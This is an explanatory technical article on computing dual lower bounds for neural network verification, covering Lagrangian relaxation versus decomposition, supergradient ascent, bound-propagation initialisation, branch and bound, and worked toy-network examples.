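# Supergradient ascent for dual bounds in neural network verification: its slow convergence, and learned ascent directions

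## What a verification bound is and why multipliers produce one

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some region, or finding an input on which it does not. Interest in it comes largely from safety-critical uses, such as driving and medical diagnosis, and from the discovery of adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies because of changes too small for a person to notice. Bollig (2026) explains in *Verification of Neural Networks* that nobody tries to prove an image classifier correct outright because the proof would require a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog, and such a definition would make the network mostly unnecessary. Robustness is much easier to define because it requires only that small changes to a given image do not change its classification.

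An attack algorithm can disprove robustness by finding a misclassified input in the region. If it finds none, the network may still be vulnerable, because attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist, as Jaeckle (2022) notes in *Towards Robust Machine Learning with Graph Neural Networks*. A verifier has to cover infinitely many inputs at once, and usually does so by computing a number that the network's output cannot fall below.

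### The sign of a minimum

Most verifiers begin by folding the property into the network. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, did this with one additional output neuron, whose value is non-negative exactly when the property holds. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, call the result the canonical form, and it is available for any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the original outputs. Write f for the rewritten network, with its single output, and C for the input region. The property holds throughout C when

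min f(x) over all x in C ≥ 0,

so the verifier needs only the sign of this minimum.

In the case of adversarial robustness, C contains every image within some distance ε of a given image; often this means that no pixel changes by more than ε. The rewritten network subtracts the score of a rival class from the score of the correct class, and its output is the margin between them. If the margin stays positive over all of C, no permitted change can put the rival ahead. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, treat each rival class as a separate problem. (They maximise the violation of the property instead of minimising the margin, which reverses all the signs.)

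A toy network shows how bounds can differ. Its one input x lies between −1 and 1 and feeds two hidden units. Each unit applies a ReLU, which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise, and the network outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The two terms cancel for every x, so the true minimum is 0 and the property holds. A method that treats the hidden units separately does not account for this cancellation and so fails to prove the property.

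Computing the minimum exactly is hard because of the ReLUs. Each one either passes its input or blocks it, and once these phases are fixed, the network is linear and the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which solvers handle quickly. But the number of phase patterns can double with each additional ReLU. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Katz and colleagues published an argument for this in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the argument, repaired them, and showed that the problem remains NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. They also showed that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from choosing the phases.

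Early exact methods soon reached their limits in practice. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) mentions one exact verifier that could take several hours on a network of 300 neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that include a network with 138 million parameters.

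Verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on the minimum. If the bound is zero or above, the property holds. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the network may violate the property or the bound may be too loose. Dvijotham and colleagues describe such a method as sound but incomplete, meaning that it never proves a false property but fails to prove some true ones.

### Intermediate bounds and the triangle relaxation

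Before bounding the output, a verifier needs intermediate bounds l ≤ z ≤ u on every hidden pre-activation z, the value that enters a ReLU. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network layer by layer and assumes the worst case at each step. In the toy network, both pre-activations lie in [−1, 1], so both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 1], and the interval bound on their difference is 0 − 1 = −1. No input reaches this value, because x would have to be 1 in one unit and at most 0 in the other.

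Intermediate bounds also sort the units. If u ≤ 0 the ReLU always returns zero, and if l ≥ 0 it always returns its input, so in both cases it is linear over the region. Only the ambiguous units, with l < 0 < u, need an approximation. For these Ehlers replaced the equation y = ReLU(z) by three inequalities:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together they describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. Replacing each ReLU with its triangle turns minimising the output into a linear program. Later papers call this the triangle relaxation or the Planet relaxation.

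In the toy network, the first ReLU output has a plus sign, so the minimisation pushes it down to max(0, x). The second has a minus sign, so the minimisation raises it to the upper edge of its triangle, (x + 1)/2. The objective is then max(0, x) − (x + 1)/2, which is 0 at both ends of the interval and reaches its minimum of −0.5 at x = 0. The triangle-relaxation bound is therefore −0.5, which is better than −1 but still too low to prove the property.

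Wider intermediate bounds make the triangle relaxation looser. At z = 0 the triangle's height is −ul/(u − l), which is 0.5 for the interval [−1, 1] and doubles if both limits double. Loose bounds in early layers therefore loosen the bounds computed after them. But a verifier must find two bounds for every hidden unit, and De Palma and colleagues observe that computing them can easily become the bottleneck. The usual compromise is to use a fast one-pass method for the hidden units and a slower relaxation for the output alone.

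As the perturbation radius grows, the number of ambiguous units rises rapidly and the linear relaxations loosen (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*). Semidefinite relaxations are tighter, but those the paper discusses require too much computation beyond about 10,000 neurons, whereas methods based on linear relaxations can handle networks with millions.

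### Pricing a constraint

An off-the-shelf solver can find the triangle bound by treating the network as a generic linear program. However, Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* that most formulations of this kind give a valid bound only once the solver has reached the optimum. Another method is to remove a constraint that makes the problem hard to solve and add a penalty to the objective, equal to a Lagrange multiplier ρ times the amount by which a candidate solution violates that constraint. The new objective is then minimised subject to the remaining constraints.

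Let F(z) be the output as a function of the network's internal values z, let h(z) = 0 be the awkward constraint, and let Z be the set that the remaining constraints allow. The dual function q satisfies

q(ρ) = min over z in Z of [F(z) + ρ·h(z)] ≤ min over z in Z with h(z) = 0 of F(z).

This inequality is weak duality. It holds because h(z) is zero at every point that satisfies the deleted constraint, so the multiplier term is zero there and the objective keeps its original value. The minimisation on the left ranges over all those points and others, so its result cannot be higher than the original minimum.

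The value q(ρ) is a lower bound on the true minimum however ρ was chosen, whether by guesswork, an optimiser that stopped early or another neural network. A poor choice makes the bound looser but still valid. However, the verifier must carry out the inner minimisation exactly, or at least never overestimate its result, so designers choose which constraints to delete to make that step easy. The guarantee also assumes exact real arithmetic, so rounding errors on a computer can invalidate it.

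The toy network shows the mechanism with a single multiplier. Call its two pre-activations z₁ and z₂. Both equal x, so z₁ = z₂, and this is the fact that interval arithmetic ignores. Pricing it gives

q(ρ) = min over z₁, z₂ in [−1, 1] of [ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + ρ(z₂ − z₁)].

The two variables no longer interact, so each can be minimised separately. With ρ = 0, violating the constraint carries no penalty, and the dual bound is the interval bound, −1. With ρ = 0.5, the part in z₁ becomes |z₁|/2, whose minimum is 0, and the part in z₂ becomes −|z₂|/2, whose minimum is −0.5, so the dual bound is −0.5. Setting ρ = 3 gives −5, which is a valid lower bound on the output but too loose to be useful. On real networks, the same method needs one multiplier for each hidden pre-activation in every layer.

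### Concave functions and supergradients

The graph of the toy dual function against ρ is shaped like a tent. It rises from −1 at ρ = 0 to −0.5 at ρ = 0.5, falls back to −1 at ρ = 1, and drops more steeply outside that range. The function is concave, meaning a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph.

Every dual function is concave. For a fixed z, F(z) + ρ·h(z) is a straight line in ρ, and q(ρ) is the lowest value among these lines at ρ. *Lagrange duality*, a set of Georgia Tech course notes, stresses that this holds even when the original problem is not convex. Finding good multipliers is therefore far easier than solving the original problem, because any point on a concave function that is highest in its own neighbourhood is highest overall.

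The tent does have corners, and at a corner the ordinary slope does not exist. The substitute is a supergradient. Boyd, in his Stanford lecture slides, defines it by a global inequality, which for the dual function says that g is a supergradient at ρ if

q(ρ′) ≤ q(ρ) + g·(ρ′ − ρ) for every ρ′.

In the picture, g is the slope of a straight line that touches the tent at ρ and never goes below the tent. At ρ = 0.25, on the left side, the only such slope is 1. At the peak, every slope from −1 to 1 qualifies. One of these is zero, and a horizontal line through the peak lies on or above the whole graph, so the peak is the maximum. Supergradient ascent looks for that point by repeatedly moving the multipliers along a supergradient.

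### Two gaps with different remedies

The toy network's interval bound is −1, and its true minimum is 0. Changing the multiplier from ρ = 0 to ρ = 0.5 raised the bound to −0.5, which closed half of the gap. No multiplier can close the other half, because the tent-shaped bound never exceeds −0.5.

The peak of q equals the triangle bound, even though the formula for q contains true ReLUs and no triangles. Salman and colleagues proved that this is general. The highest attainable dual bound is the same whether the multipliers are applied to the layer constraints of the original network or to those of its best layer-by-layer convex relaxation, and it equals the optimum of that relaxation. They call this limit a barrier, and for ReLU networks the relaxation that sets it is the triangle.

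They also measured how much it matters, using more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxation exactly on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images. The exact optimum certified only slightly larger perturbations than a fast approximate method did. The smallest perturbations at which an attack succeeded were still about 1.5 to 5 times the certified size. Part of that difference may arise because the attack need not find the smallest harmful change. Still, the experiment suggests that the second gap is larger on many networks, and that improving the multipliers alone will not make an incomplete verifier complete.

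### Branch and bound

To close the second gap, a verifier must either use a tighter relaxation or split the problem, as branch and bound does. The method starts with a lower bound for the whole region and an upper bound, which can be the output at any input in the region (*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, 2017). If the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is not, the verifier splits the problem, typically by taking one ambiguous ReLU and treating z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as separate cases, as in the example in *Fast and Complete* (2020). Within each case that unit is linear, so its triangle disappears. The verifier then bounds both subproblems, discards any whose lower bound is no longer negative, and splits the others again. It stops when no subproblem remains or when it finds an input with a negative output. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network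 Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that several earlier verifiers, including some described in quite different terms, are special cases of this scheme.

One split is enough for the toy network. If the first pre-activation is non-negative, then x lies in [0, 1], the second unit is no longer ambiguous, and the output is x − x = 0. If it is negative, both units are inactive and the output is 0 − 0 = 0. Both lower bounds rise to 0, provided the verifier recomputes the intermediate bounds after the split. If it kept the old range [−1, 1] for the second unit, both lower bounds would stay at −0.5.

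Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 combine branch and bound with fast linear bounds on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,982 by proof and the rest by counterexample. A deliberately minimal entry that computes similar linear bounds but never splits proved 544. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, because the minimal tool ran without a graphics processor.

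The verifier spends most of its computation on lower bounds. An upper bound takes one evaluation of the network, but each lower bound requires work on a large convex relaxation, and a hard property can generate many subproblems. Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar (2021), in *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification*, identify lower-bound estimation as the bottleneck of most branch-and-bound algorithms for this reason. Multipliers help because every ρ gives a valid lower bound, so the verifier can stop working on a subproblem as soon as its bound reaches zero, even if that bound is not the best possible. How soon that happens depends on how fast the multipliers improve and which constraints they apply to.

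## Choosing which constraints to price

The toy network had one obvious constraint to move into the objective with a multiplier, z₁ = z₂. A network with several layers has thousands of constraints, and setting up the dual means choosing which to move into the objective and which to keep in the inner minimisation. Keeping a constraint can only raise the bound at given multipliers, because the minimisation then ranges over fewer points. It can also make the minimisation harder, and keeping every constraint leaves the original NP-hard problem.

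Dvijotham and colleagues assigned Lagrange multipliers to almost all the constraints, for both the linear layers and the activations. Two years later, Bunel and colleagues found a way to use about half as many multipliers and still solve the inner problem in closed form.

To compare them, we number the layers from 1 to n and write y₀ for the input x. Layer k has weights W_k and biases b_k, and computes the pre-activations z_k = W_k y_{k−1} + b_k. Each hidden layer then applies the ReLU, y_k = ReLU(z_k), and the output is the single number z_n.

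### Lagrangian relaxation: pricing layers and activations

The dual of Dvijotham and colleagues has two families of multipliers. The multipliers μ_k price the linear equation that produces z_k, and the multipliers λ_k price the equation y_k = ReLU(z_k). Written as a lower bound, the dual function is

d(μ, λ) = min [ W_n y_{n−1} + b_n + Σ μ_k·(z_k − W_k y_{k−1} − b_k) + Σ λ_k·(y_k − ReLU(z_k)) ],

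where both sums run over the hidden layers, k = 1 to n − 1. The only constraints left are that x lies in C, that each z_k lies between its intermediate bounds l_k and u_k, and that each y_k lies between ReLU(l_k) and ReLU(u_k).

No remaining constraint links one variable to another, except those that define C, so the minimum splits into small pieces. To write them compactly, set μ_n = −1 and let c_k = W_{k+1}ᵀμ_{k+1}, which carries the multipliers of the next layer back through its weights. Apart from constants, the pieces are:

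- for the input, the minimum of −(W₁ᵀμ₁)·x over C;
- for each activation y, the minimum of (λ − c)y, which lies at one end of its range;
- for each pre-activation z, the minimum of μz − λReLU(z), which consists of two straight segments and so reaches its minimum at l, at u or at the bend at 0.

The input piece is easy to solve whenever a linear function can be minimised quickly over C. This is true of boxes, balls and some less regular sets, such as all images that differ from the original in at most a fixed number of pixels. Other activations change only the last piece, which Dvijotham and colleagues work out for sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling units.

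The constraints that receive multipliers are all equations, so the multipliers can take any sign and an ascent method never has to project them back into an allowed range. Dvijotham and colleagues contrast this with an earlier dual by Kolter and Wong, which restricted the multipliers and became non-convex once its designers removed the restrictions.

The weakness of this dual is that z and y are now separate variables. The inner minimisation can therefore combine a pre-activation of 1 with a ReLU output of 0, which no ReLU can produce, and only the multiplier λ penalises this.

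### Lagrangian decomposition: pricing only the disagreement

Bunel and colleagues start from the triangle relaxation and sort its constraints into groups. Each group contains one layer of activations and the linear layer after it. The first linear layer has no activations before it, so it shares a group with the input region C.

Every hidden pre-activation then belongs to two groups, since one group computes it and the next feeds it into a ReLU. The method gives each group its own copy. The copy z_{A,k} comes out of linear layer k, and the copy z_{B,k} enters the activations of layer k. A new constraint, z_{A,k} = z_{B,k}, forces the copies to agree, and it is the only one that receives a price. This technique, Lagrangian decomposition or variable splitting, goes back to work by Guignard and Kim in 1987. The dual function is

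q(ρ) = min [ z_{A,n} + Σ ρ_k·(z_{B,k} − z_{A,k}) ],

subject to

- x in C and z_{A,1} = W₁x + b₁;
- for each hidden layer k, every pair of entries of z_{B,k} and y_k in the triangle of its unit, and z_{A,k+1} = W_{k+1}y_k + b_{k+1}.

For a unit that is not ambiguous, the triangle shrinks to a line segment.

The A copies can be eliminated by substituting the linear equations. With ρ_n = −1 and c_k = W_{k+1}ᵀρ_{k+1}, this leaves

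q(ρ) = −Σ ρ_k·b_k + min over x in C of [−(W₁ᵀρ₁)·x] + Σ over hidden units of min [ρz_B − cy],

where the first sum now includes k = n. Each hidden unit contributes the minimum of a linear function over its own triangle, and a linear function on a triangle is always lowest at a corner. The corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so an ambiguous unit contributes

min(ρl, 0, (ρ − c)u).

All three corners lie on the graph of the ReLU, which is why the toy dual in the previous section gives the triangle bound even though it is written with true ReLUs.

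Each group has to put the linear layer after the activations it takes as input. If the linear layer came first, every pre-activation in the group would depend on all the activations of the previous layer, and the units could not be minimised one at a time. In Bunel and colleagues' grouping, the weights only determine the coefficients c.

The decomposition needs one multiplier for each hidden pre-activation, while the relaxation needs two. The convolutional network in the main experiment below has 6,244 hidden units, so the decomposition has 6,244 multipliers and the relaxation has 12,488.

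### The toy network's dual function

In the toy network, W₁ is a column of two ones, W₂ is the row (1, −1), and all biases are zero. The two pre-activations have multipliers ρ₁ and ρ₂.

The input piece is the minimum of −(ρ₁ + ρ₂)x for x between −1 and 1, which is −|ρ₁ + ρ₂|. The coefficients c are −1 for the first unit and 1 for the second. Both units have l = −1 and u = 1, so the corner formula gives min(−ρ₁, 0, 1 + ρ₁) and min(−ρ₂, 0, ρ₂ − 1). Altogether,

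q(ρ) = −|ρ₁ + ρ₂| + min(−ρ₁, 0, 1 + ρ₁) + min(−ρ₂, 0, ρ₂ − 1).

With both multipliers at zero, the value is −1, the interval bound. In the last term, −ρ₂ and ρ₂ − 1 add up to −1, so the smaller is at most −0.5, and it equals −0.5 only when ρ₂ = 0.5. The other two terms are never positive. With ρ₂ = 0.5, both are zero when ρ₁ = −0.5, because the multipliers cancel in the first term and the second term is min(0.5, 0, 0.5). The maximum is therefore −0.5, reached only at (−0.5, 0.5).

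Setting ρ₁ = −ρ and ρ₂ = ρ in this dual function removes the input term and leaves exactly the tent-shaped, single-multiplier dual of the previous section. Constructing that dual required noticing that z₁ and z₂ were equal. The decomposition instead has a multiplier for each unit's link to the input, and maximising over both gives them opposite values.

### Equal maxima and unequal bounds

Both duals have the triangle bound as their maximum, so an optimiser run to convergence would reach the same bound with either. For q, this follows from linear programming duality. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, their dual is equivalent to the dual of the same linear program.

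In practice a verifier usually stops much earlier, and then it needs a good bound from multipliers that are still wrong. De Palma and colleagues compare the two duals at such points in their Theorem 2. For a ReLU network and any multipliers μ and λ,

q(μ) ≥ d(μ, λ),

with equality if λ_k = W_{k+1}ᵀμ_{k+1} for every hidden layer, again taking μ_n = −1. In words, if someone takes any multipliers for the relaxation, throws away λ and uses μ as the multipliers of the decomposition, the bound stays the same or improves.

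The proof comes down to a single hidden unit. In the decomposition, the unit contributes the minimum of μz − cy over the three corners of its triangle. Since y = ReLU(z) at each corner, the expression can be rewritten there as

[μz − λReLU(z)] + (λ − c)y.

The relaxation contains the same two parts but minimises them separately, so it may use one value of z in the first part and an incompatible value of y in the second. The sum of the two separate minima never exceeds the minimum of the sum. If λ = c, the second part vanishes, so separating the parts does not lower the bound.

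The toy network shows how large the loss can be. Give the relaxation the best possible linear multipliers, μ = (−0.5, 0.5), and vary λ:

| λ | Bound from the relaxation |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.5 |
| (−1.5, 1.5) | −1.5 |

The decomposition's bound at the same μ is −0.5. With λ = (0, 0), the relaxation gives a looser bound than interval arithmetic, even though its linear multipliers are already optimal. Its inner minimisation gives the first unit a pre-activation of 1 and an output of 0, and the second a pre-activation of −1 and an output of 1.

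The relaxation searches over all the entries of μ and λ. The equations λ_k = W_{k+1}ᵀμ_{k+1} define a subspace with half as many dimensions, on which the two dual functions are equal. From any point outside the subspace, changing λ to satisfy these equations while keeping μ fixed never lowers the bound. The subspace therefore contains a maximum of the whole problem, and the decomposition searches only within it.

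The theorem also implies that q(μ) is the maximum of d(μ, λ) over all λ. The decomposition therefore optimizes over λ implicitly, whereas ascent on the relaxation has to find the best λ step by step. In a deep network, the best λ for one layer changes during the ascent because it depends on the current μ of the next layer. Salman and colleagues had stated the same restricted problem in an appendix in 2019, but they did not examine its advantages for iterative methods.

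The theorem compares the duals at the same μ, but two optimisers working on different functions will soon have different values of μ. It therefore does not guarantee that ascent on q will have the tighter bound after a given amount of time. An iteration on the decomposition also takes longer, because the inner problem keeps more constraints. Experiments are needed to tell whether the smaller space makes up for this.

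### The comparison on CIFAR-10

De Palma and colleagues tested it on a convolutional network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer. They trained the network on adversarial examples with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value, then computed bounds for perturbations of up to 12/255. Each CIFAR-10 test image had nine margins to bound, one for each wrong class. They bounded the margins from above instead of below, which changes only signs. They used the commercial solver Gurobi to compute the exact optimum of the triangle relaxation, then measured each method's gap to it.

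Three of the methods isolate the effect of the dual:

- DSG+ runs supergradient ascent on the relaxation, d(μ, λ).
- Dec-DSG+ takes the final μ from DSG+ and evaluates q(μ), as Theorem 2 suggests.
- Supergradient runs the ascent on the decomposition, q(ρ), from the beginning.

DSG+ and Supergradient used the same intermediate bounds, starting bound (from a one-pass bound propagation method), update rule and step sizes, which the researchers report worked best for both. They set the iteration counts so that both methods took the same average time, and repeated the comparison at three time budgets. In a later experiment matched the same way, Supergradient completed only 160 iterations in roughly the time DSG+ needed for 260.

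Supergradient produced consistently smaller gaps than DSG+, and Dec-DSG+ came between them. A proximal method on the same decomposition produced even smaller gaps on average. The paper plots the distributions of the gaps but does not tabulate their sizes, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than how much they differ.

Dec-DSG+ and DSG+ use the same μ, so the advantage of Dec-DSG+ comes entirely from replacing a poor λ. Bunel and colleagues (2020) report in an appendix that this replacement strictly improved the bound for most of the multipliers that DSG+ found. It takes only one evaluation of q, so it adds little computation for anyone already running the older dual. But they also found that direct ascent on q was better in the vast majority of cases. DSG+ chooses μ to work well with its current λ, and that μ need not be a good choice for q.

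The order does not seem to depend on the starting point or the training method. The 2020 version of the experiment started from a looser propagation bound and produced the same order. Both papers also report tests on a network trained without any robustness objective, with perturbations of up to 5/255. On that network, the decomposition's advantage over DSG+ was larger, and for some properties the DSG+ bounds were still rather loose after 1,040 iterations. All this evidence comes from one research group and one architecture, but the group implemented both duals in a common framework, which removes many of the usual reasons to distrust such a comparison.

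Stopping an ordinary linear programming solver early did not work as a substitute. When De Palma and colleagues gave Gurobi a time limit, its bounds became much worse and its running time hardly fell, because each step of its algorithm takes a long time.

### The effect on complete verification

Tighter bounds are useful in a complete verifier only if they help it finish sooner. Bunel and colleagues ran the same branch-and-bound verifier with each dual on robustness properties of three CIFAR-10 networks (Base, Wide and Deep), with a one-hour limit per property. Each bound computation again took roughly the same time under either dual.

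| Network | Properties | Mean time, DSG+ | Mean time, Supergradient | Timeouts, DSG+ | Timeouts, Supergradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,666 | 427 s | 377 s | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Wide | 300 | 1,049 s | 920 s | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Deep | 250 | 509 s | 390 s | 9.6% | 7.2% |

Changing the dual reduced the mean time by about 12% on Base and Wide and by 23% on Deep. The verifier also solved fewer subproblems on all three networks, as expected if better bounds let it discard them sooner.

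De Palma and colleagues repeated the test on 100 properties per network from the same collection. This selection is now known as the OVAL benchmark, and its perturbation sizes make each property hard. The savings in mean time were smaller, between 4% and 12%, and Supergradient timed out on one fewer property than DSG+ on each network. The average number of subproblems fell on Deep but rose slightly on Wide and by about 9% on Base, so the time saved on those last two networks did not come from a smaller search.

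## Running supergradient ascent step by step

Supergradient ascent on the decomposition is a short loop. De Palma and colleagues give it as their Algorithm 1, and with one addition it runs as follows:

1. Compute the intermediate bounds l and u of every hidden pre-activation, and keep them fixed from then on.
2. Choose starting multipliers ρ.
3. Solve the inner minimisation at ρ. This gives the bound q(ρ) and a value for both copies, z_A and z_B, of every hidden pre-activation.
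4. If q(ρ) is the highest bound so far, store it together with ρ.
5. Replace ρ by ρ + s(z_B − z_A), where s is the step size.
6. Go back to line 3, or stop and return the stored bound.

Line 4 is the addition. The published algorithm returns the bound at the final multipliers, which can be lower than an earlier one.

To compute the intermediate bounds in line 1, De Palma and colleagues run two fast one-pass methods and keep the tighter result for each layer. They advise against using supergradient ascent for this step because a single subproblem can need thousands of these bounds.

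### Starting multipliers

The simplest initialization sets every multiplier to zero, which gives the interval bound. If the intermediate bounds come from a better method than interval arithmetic, this initialization gives the bound computed by one interval step from the last hidden layer to the output.

Bound propagation usually provides a better start. It encloses each ambiguous ReLU between two straight lines,

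αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

and carries these lines backwards through the network until the output has a lower bound that is linear in the input x. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The slope α of the lower line can be anything from 0 to 1, and methods differ in how they choose it. CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, sets α to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise. The method that Wong and Kolter published in the same year uses α = u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel.

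Proposition 3 of De Palma and colleagues shows how to turn any such bound into multipliers with exactly the same dual bound. Starting from ρ_n = −1, go backwards through the hidden layers, compute c_k = W_{k+1}ᵀρ_{k+1}, and for each ambiguous unit set

ρ = αc if c < 0, and ρ = cu/(u − l) if c ≥ 0.

A unit that always passes its input gets ρ = c, and a unit that always blocks it gets ρ = 0. The whole computation takes one backward pass, much like the one that computes gradients during training.

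The corner formula, min(ρl, 0, (ρ − c)u), shows why the two bounds agree. If c is negative, neither ρl nor (ρ − c)u is below zero, so the unit contributes nothing. If c is positive, both equal cul/(u − l), so the unit lowers the bound by c times the height of the upper line at z = 0. Bound propagation subtracts the same amount when it replaces the ReLU with that line. An ascent that starts here and keeps its best bound therefore never ends with a lower bound than bound propagation gives.

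In the toy network, c is −1 for the first unit and 1 for the second, and both units have l = −1 and u = 1. The three starts compare as follows:

| Start | ρ | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | (0, 0) | −1 |
| CROWN | (−1, 0.5) | −1 |
| Wong–Kolter | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 |

Wong and Kolter's lines happen to be ideal for this network. They bound the output from below by x/2 − (x + 1)/2, in which x cancels, leaving −0.5. CROWN's lines give x − (x + 1)/2, which falls to −1 at x = −1. Since u = −l here, α = 0 is an equally valid choice under CROWN's rule, but it also gives −1.

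On real networks the order is usually reversed. De Palma and colleagues found CROWN's bounds much tighter on average than Wong and Kolter's on their CIFAR-10 network, so they start from CROWN. They also report that the iterative methods took about a thousand times as long as CROWN. A verifier can therefore compute both starting points and use the one with the higher bound, with almost no extra time.

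Inside branch and bound, a subproblem can also inherit its parent's final multipliers. If the intermediate bounds are at least as tight as before, these multipliers give a bound at least as tight as the parent's, because a split only removes points from the inner minimisation. Bunel and colleagues start subproblems this way, as do De Palma and colleagues, who use CROWN only for the original problem. De Palma and colleagues attribute part of iterative methods' advantage over bound propagation in branch and bound to this inheritance, since propagation cannot pass multipliers from parent to child.

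However, a new backward pass sometimes gives a better starting point than inherited multipliers. Suppose the verifier has reached the best multipliers for the toy network, (−0.5, 0.5), and then splits on the first ReLU. In the branch where both units pass their input, the inherited multipliers still give a bound of −0.5. A new backward pass gives the multipliers (−1, 1) and a bound of 0, which proves the property in that branch without any ascent.

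### Solving the inner minimisation

The minimisation splits, as before, into one small problem for the input and one for each hidden unit. The ascent needs the solutions of these problems as well as their minimum values.

With v = W₁ᵀρ₁, the input problem is to minimise −v·x over C. If C is a box, each coordinate of x goes to its upper limit where v is non-negative and to its lower limit where v is negative, so the solution is a corner. If C is a ball of radius ε around x̄, the solution is x = x̄ + εv/‖v‖. (De Palma and colleagues print this formula with ρ₁ in place of v. That must be a slip, because ρ₁ has one entry per hidden unit and x has one per input.) The first layer then gives z_{A,1} = W₁x + b₁.

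For a hidden unit, the solution depends on its intermediate bounds:

| Unit | Candidates for z_B | Value to minimise | Activation y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | l, 0 or u | ρl, 0 or (ρ − c)u | 0, 0 or u |
| Always passes | l or u | (ρ − c)z_B | z_B |
| Always blocks | l or u | ρz_B | 0 |

Once every unit in layer k has its y, the next linear layer gives z_{A,k+1} = W_{k+1}y_k + b_{k+1}. The sum of the minima and the bias terms is q(ρ).

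Each iteration therefore multiplies once by each weight matrix and once by its transpose, which takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the network. Both papers point out that the verifier can do this with the convolution routines of an ordinary deep learning library, without writing out convolutional layers as huge, mostly redundant matrices. The layers can also be computed in parallel, because all the multipliers are known in advance: c_k depends only on ρ_{k+1}, and z_{A,k+1} depends only on the activations chosen in layer k. In bound propagation, each layer's computation depends on the result of the layer after it.

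The minimisation also produces an input, x. De Palma and colleagues run the network on the last such x to get an upper bound on the true minimum. If the output is negative, x is a counterexample and the search ends.

When two candidates tie, either choice gives the same bound and a valid supergradient, but the supergradients can differ a lot. Ties are common at the start because the multipliers from bound propagation put every ambiguous unit with positive c at a tie between l and u. From the CROWN start on the toy network, choosing the smaller z at ties gives the supergradient (1, 0), and a step of size 0.5 reaches the best multipliers. Choosing the larger z gives (2, 2), and the same step size lowers the bound from −1 to −3.

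### The supergradient and the update

With z_A and z_B fixed at the values just found, the objective is a linear function of ρ with slope z_B − z_A. This function equals q at the current multipliers and is never below q, because q takes the minimum over all permitted values. So z_B − z_A is a supergradient of q at the current multipliers.

Each entry of the supergradient measures the difference between the two copies of one pre-activation. If z_B is larger than z_A, the update raises that unit's multiplier, which penalises a large z_B more in the next minimisation. If the copies are equal, the multiplier does not change.

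The plain update adds s(z_B − z_A) to ρ. De Palma et al. and Jaeckle et al. instead use Adam, an update rule from neural network training. For each multiplier, Adam keeps a running average of its supergradient entries and another of their squares, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. Multipliers for units with a narrow range of pre-activations then change about as fast as those for units with a wide range, and a multiplier whose supergradient entry keeps switching sign changes more slowly.

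The two groups used these settings:

| Experiment | Start | Iterations | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma and colleagues, bounds alone | CROWN | three budgets | 10⁻² falling linearly to 10⁻⁴ |
| De Palma and colleagues, branch and bound | parent, or CROWN for the original problem | 160 | 10⁻³ falling linearly to 10⁻⁴ |
| Jaeckle and colleagues, branch and bound | parent, or Wong–Kolter | 500 | 10⁻⁴ |

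De Palma and colleagues lowered the initial step size in branch and bound because inherited multipliers are already fairly good. They also tried constant steps and steps proportional to 1/t, where t is the iteration number, but both did worse than steps that decreased linearly. They report this comparison only for ascent on the older dual of Dvijotham and colleagues, so it is weaker evidence about step sizes for the decomposition.

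With these settings, ascent can correct only small errors in the starting multipliers. Adam typically moves a multiplier by no more than about the step size in each iteration. A multiplier that always moves in the same direction travels about 0.09 over 160 iterations with steps falling from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, and about 0.05 over 500 iterations at 10⁻⁴. In the toy branch described above, the inherited multipliers were each 0.5 away from the values that prove the property.

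The settings also don't carry over automatically to other networks. Multiplying a network's output by ten doesn't change which properties hold, but it makes the best multipliers ten times as large, so the same steps cover only a tenth as much of the relative distance to them. Both groups tuned their step sizes on CIFAR-10 networks. The step sizes will probably need tuning again for a different network, and it is worth checking that the baseline in a published comparison was retuned too.

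### A run from zero

The toy network is small enough to follow the whole ascent by hand. The run below starts from ρ = (0, 0) and applies the plain update with step sizes of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, taking the larger z at ties.

| ρ | x | z_A | z_B | Supergradient | Bound | Next step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.5 |
| (−0.5, 0) | −1 | (−1, −1) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | −1.5 | 0.25 |
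| (−0.25, 0.5) | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | – |

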